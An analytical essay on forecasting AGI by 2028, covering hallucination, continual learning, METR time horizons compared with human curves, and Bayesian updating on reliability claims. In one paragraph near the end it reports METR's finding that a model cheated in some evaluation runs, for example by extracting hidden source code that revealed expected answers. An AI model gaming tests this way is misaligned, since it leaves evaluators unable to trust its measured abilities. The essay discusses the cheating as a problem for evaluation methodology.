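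Khoja and Hiscott thought known methods could reduce hallucination because Anthropic's models hallucinated far less often on SimpleQA than GPT-5, which did so on more than 30% of questions. They were similarly optimistic about vision, where scores on part of a spatial reasoning test had risen from 43.8% to 70.8% in 15 months, compared with a human average of 88.9%. They had less evidence for their optimism about intuitive physics. The best models were barely better than chance at judging whether a video was physically possible, and Khoja and Hiscott relied on the general tendency of AI to improve.

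Continual learning was different because nobody had a working method for it. A model's internal numbers stay fixed after training. Khoja and Hiscott thought one breakthrough would probably be enough, perhaps a way to make lasting changes to those numbers during use.

A reliability result should change this forecast very little. Avoiding hallucination is worth 4 points, so a system with every other point would score 96 and pass while still hallucinating. A system that scored zero on long-term storage, which is worth 10 points, couldn't pass. Even if the threshold were 100, continual learning would affect the forecast more because it is the harder obstacle. Suppose a forecaster gives continual learning a 55% chance of being solved by the end of 2028, gives everything else together a 91% chance, and treats the two as independent. The chance of both is then 50%, which is Khoja's figure. A cure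 for hallucination that raised the second number to 95% would raise the forecast only to 52%, while a breakthrough in continual learning that raised the first to 95% would raise it to 86%.

Events since October 2025 have mostly supported the claim about hallucination. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis's tests was 4%, and its false answers as a share of all questions were lower. The same result on SimpleQA would be under the 5% limit. But GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% shows that even when a method exists, some leading companies may not use it, or may not use it well.

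Continual learning has improved less. OpenAI added an experimental feature to its coding tool, Codex, that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes when it runs out of room in its prompt and look up earlier requirements, failed attempts and test results. This should help with long projects, but the model itself learns nothing, and Hendrycks and colleagues would call it a contortion. ixbt.com's *Что будет после AGI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind still listed continual learning among the limits of current models, and said that researchers disagree about whether existing designs can overcome those limits.

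*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a forum discussion, proposes asking forecasters about each missing ability separately, and suggests that most would then give later dates for AGI. Multiplying the separate probabilities can have that effect. If each of five obstacles has an 80% chance of being overcome in time, and they are independent, the chance of overcoming all five is only 33%. They probably aren't independent, because AI that speeds up research would help with all five. If they were perfectly correlated, the chance would remain 80%.

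### Comparing AI with people who also fail

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with people, whereas METR's time horizons measure it against a fixed success rate, such as 50%. People, too, fail more often as tasks get longer, so a fairer measure might be the longest task at which an AI still succeeds more often than people do.

METR's data make this possible, because METR recorded its human testers' failures as well as their times. Its S-shaped curve becomes a straight line if one plots the logarithm of the odds of success:

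ln(chance of success / chance of failure) = *a* − *b* × log₂(minutes)

Here *a* describes success on one-minute tasks, and *b* is the amount lost each time the task doubles in length. For the human testers, *a* is 2.55 and *b* is 0.39, which gives them a 50% horizon of 98 minutes. For GPT-5, *a* is 4.1 and *b* is 0.58, and its 50% horizon is 137 minutes. The lines cross where

log₂(minutes) = (4.1 − 2.55) / (0.58 − 0.39) ≈ 8.2

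With unrounded values, the crossover is at 269 minutes, or about four and a half hours. GPT-5 was more dependable than METR's testers on tasks up to that length and less dependable on longer ones.

Progress looks much faster on this measure. The crossing point doubled about every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every seven months over the same period. This measure also makes some demands on AI look unreasonable. The human curve implies that people would succeed at only about 3% of month-long tasks, so an AI that succeeded at half of them would be far beyond human level.

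However, the results are extremely sensitive to the human curve. The second column below uses METR's testers, who succeed at 22% of 16-hour tasks according to their curve. The third uses hypothetical people who are better or more motivated and succeed at 50%.

| Model | Crossing with METR's testers | Crossing with stronger people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 7 hours 20 minutes | 39 minutes |
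| Claude Opus 4.5 | 444 billion minutes | 36 minutes |

The figure for Opus 4.5 is more than 800,000 years because its line is almost parallel to the human one, and nearly parallel lines meet very far away, if at all. The model had not become that good at long tasks. With the stronger human curve, Opus 4.5 falls slightly behind the older Codex model.

There are good reasons to think METR's testers were weaker than people doing their own jobs. Their curve implies they fail at about 18% of six-minute tasks, which seems high for skilled professionals. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that testers failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours, while the AIs had no time limit. An employee who hasn't finished after eight hours usually continues the next day. METR puts little weight on the human curve because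 it doubts the testers had enough incentive to succeed, although it paid them extra for speed or success.

Extending the trend suggested that AI would overtake METR's testers at every task length around the middle of 2026, and stronger people by the end of that year or in 2027. Overtaking the testers would not amount to AGI, even if it has happened. Hong reported that in November no model met the standard Epoch AI would set for an employee on its own staff's tasks. The crossing point is a better measure than a fixed 50% threshold, but forecasting from it would require much better data on human performance.

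### One update, with numbers

Bayes' rule says how far a result should move a belief. Write the belief as odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the result if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

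Suppose that, before seeing any results, a forecaster gives a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) that a company's new model has gained broad ability, meaning it can do many kinds of task the old one could not. The company then announces that the new model makes half as many errors.

In the first case, the gain comes from declining to answer. The model gets as many questions right as before and declines many of those it used to get wrong. Developers can train almost any model to do this, so the forecaster expects such a result 36% of the time if the model has gained broad ability and 30% of the time if it has not. The ratio is 1.2, slightly above 1 because choosing the right questions to decline takes some ability.

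In the second case, the model makes half as many errors on law, biology and accounting tasks that the company did not train it on, and it declines tasks no more often than before. The forecaster gives this result a 40% probability if the model has gained broad ability and 5% if it has not, so the likelihood ratio is 8.

The forecaster also thinks AGI by the end of 2028 has a 60% chance if the model has gained broad ability and a 45% chance if it has not.

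| | Before the result | Declining explains it | Untrained tasks in several fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | – | 1.2 | 8 |
| Odds of broad ability | 0.25 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Chance of broad ability | 20% | 23% | 67% |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2028 | 48% | 48.5% | 55% |

The second result more than triples the chance that this model has gained broad ability, but it raises the AGI forecast by only seven points. One model's breadth is a small factor in whether AGI arrives by 2028, and obstacles such as continual learning remain.

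The last row considers the result only as evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes forecasts of what will happen if some event occurs from forecasts of what the event would cause. Greater reliability may also cause progress toward AGI, or count as progress by definition, and a forecaster should estimate those effects separately.

### Checks that set the ratio

Whether the ratio is closer to 1.2 or 8 depends on details that may be missing from an announcement. One is whether accuracy stayed the same, since higher accuracy by itself raises the lowest consistency an agent can have. For a chatbot, another is how often it declines to answer, which testers can control for by making the old version decline as often as the new one. For the company whose chatbot went from 40 false answers to 20, they could discard the old version's 20 least confident answers. If nearly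 all of those are false, the old version's confidence already showed which answers were likely to be wrong, and the new version differs only in when it answers.

Repeated runs show whether the change is larger than chance would explain. If a model has a 50% chance on each of 100 tasks, its score will typically vary by about 5 points from run to run, and the difference between two single runs by about 7. Repeated runs also help to distinguish fewer mistakes on tasks the model could already do from a new ability, as in METR's tests of GPT-5.

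The tasks should come from fields the developer did not work on, and preferably be written after the model was trained. Training on mathematics sometimes improved coding and sometimes harmed it, so a gain in the target field does not show a gain in other fields. Testers should also include tasks that a program cannot easily grade.

If people added rules, a database or a checker to a model, testers should remove the addition and run the tests again. If an encyclopedia filter halves a chatbot's false statements but the gain disappears when the filter is removed, the ratio for a claim about the model should return to about 1. The ratio should be higher if the gain remains after the removal, or if it appears in subjects the added knowledge never covered.

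The testing software should stay the same too. When METR changed its tasks and testing software together in January 2026, its time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, even though the models had not changed (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The analysis can also affect the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

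Cheating can spoil the comparison even when both versions are tested with the same harness. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR thinks the prompts in a harness can affect how often models cheat. Testers therefore need to apply the same rules about cheating to both versions and publish the results with and without the suspect runs.

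A forecaster should multiply the likelihood ratios from successful tests only if the results are independent. Gains in law, biology and accounting might share one cause, such as better reading of instructions. Three gains that each have a ratio of 2 would have a combined ratio of 8 if they were independent, but perhaps little more than 2 if they shared a cause.

Companies also choose which results to announce. Suppose a model without broad ability has a 5% chance of an impressive gain on any one test. If its developer runs 20 independent tests and publishes the best result, the chance of at least one such gain is 64%. The likelihood ratio for the announcement is then at most about 1.6, even if a model with broad ability would be certain to produce it. Choosing the tests before anyone sees the scores avoids this problem.
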